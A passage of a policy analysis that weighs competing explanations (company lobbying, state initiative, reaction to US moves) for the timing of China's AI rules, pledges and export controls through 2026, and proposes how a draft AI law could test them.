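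The Carnegie Endowment offers a version of this account in which the state tightens control when it feels technologically strong and loosens it when it feels weak. This fits the softening of 2023, because ChatGPT had shaken Beijing's confidence. On this account, DeepSeek's success in January 2025 should have led to stricter rules. Regulators soon issued the labelling rules, but they had published a draft in September 2024, before DeepSeek's success, and the AI law's prospects worsened in spring 2025. The Carnegie Endowment anticipated a mixed result because the economy was still weak, but a theory that allows for both stricter and looser rules is hard to test.

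If both companies and the state are reacting to Washington, Chinese decisions should follow American ones. Export policy fits this pattern best. According to The Straits Times, Beijing added algorithms to its export catalogue in 2020 after the first Trump administration threatened to ban TikTok. In June 2026 Washington restricted foreign access to Anthropic's strongest models, and by early July Chinese officials were discussing limits of their own. The discussions in the two countries began so close together that the American order may have hastened the Chinese plan without causing it. The sale of Manus had already given Beijing a separate reason to act.

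American politics explains the pledges less well. The United States put Zhipu on the Entity List in January 2025, yet MiniMax and 01.AI joined the Seoul commitments in February. The third version of China's AI Safety Governance Framework came out on 14 September 2026, two days after Dario Amodei called for a slower pace of development, but it could not have been written in that time, and Beijing had also published the earlier versions in September. China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026) reports that the release came at the opening of China's annual cybersecurity week, which explains the date better than American politics does.

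No single explanation fits all the dates. The evidence for company influence is strongest in the wording of domestic rules, for state influence in the AIIA pledge, and for American influence in export controls. These influences can also combine. In 2023, American chip controls made Beijing more worried about falling behind, which made officials more willing to listen to Baidu.

An official draft of the AI law would allow a better test of these accounts. If companies have much influence, the final law will probably impose narrower duties than the draft, especially where companies objected in public. If the state leads, companies will probably start publishing policies that match the draft before it becomes law. A sudden change after a new American restriction would support the third account. The accounts would be harder to test on foreign inspection, because Beijing has not published a proposal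 for companies to support or oppose.
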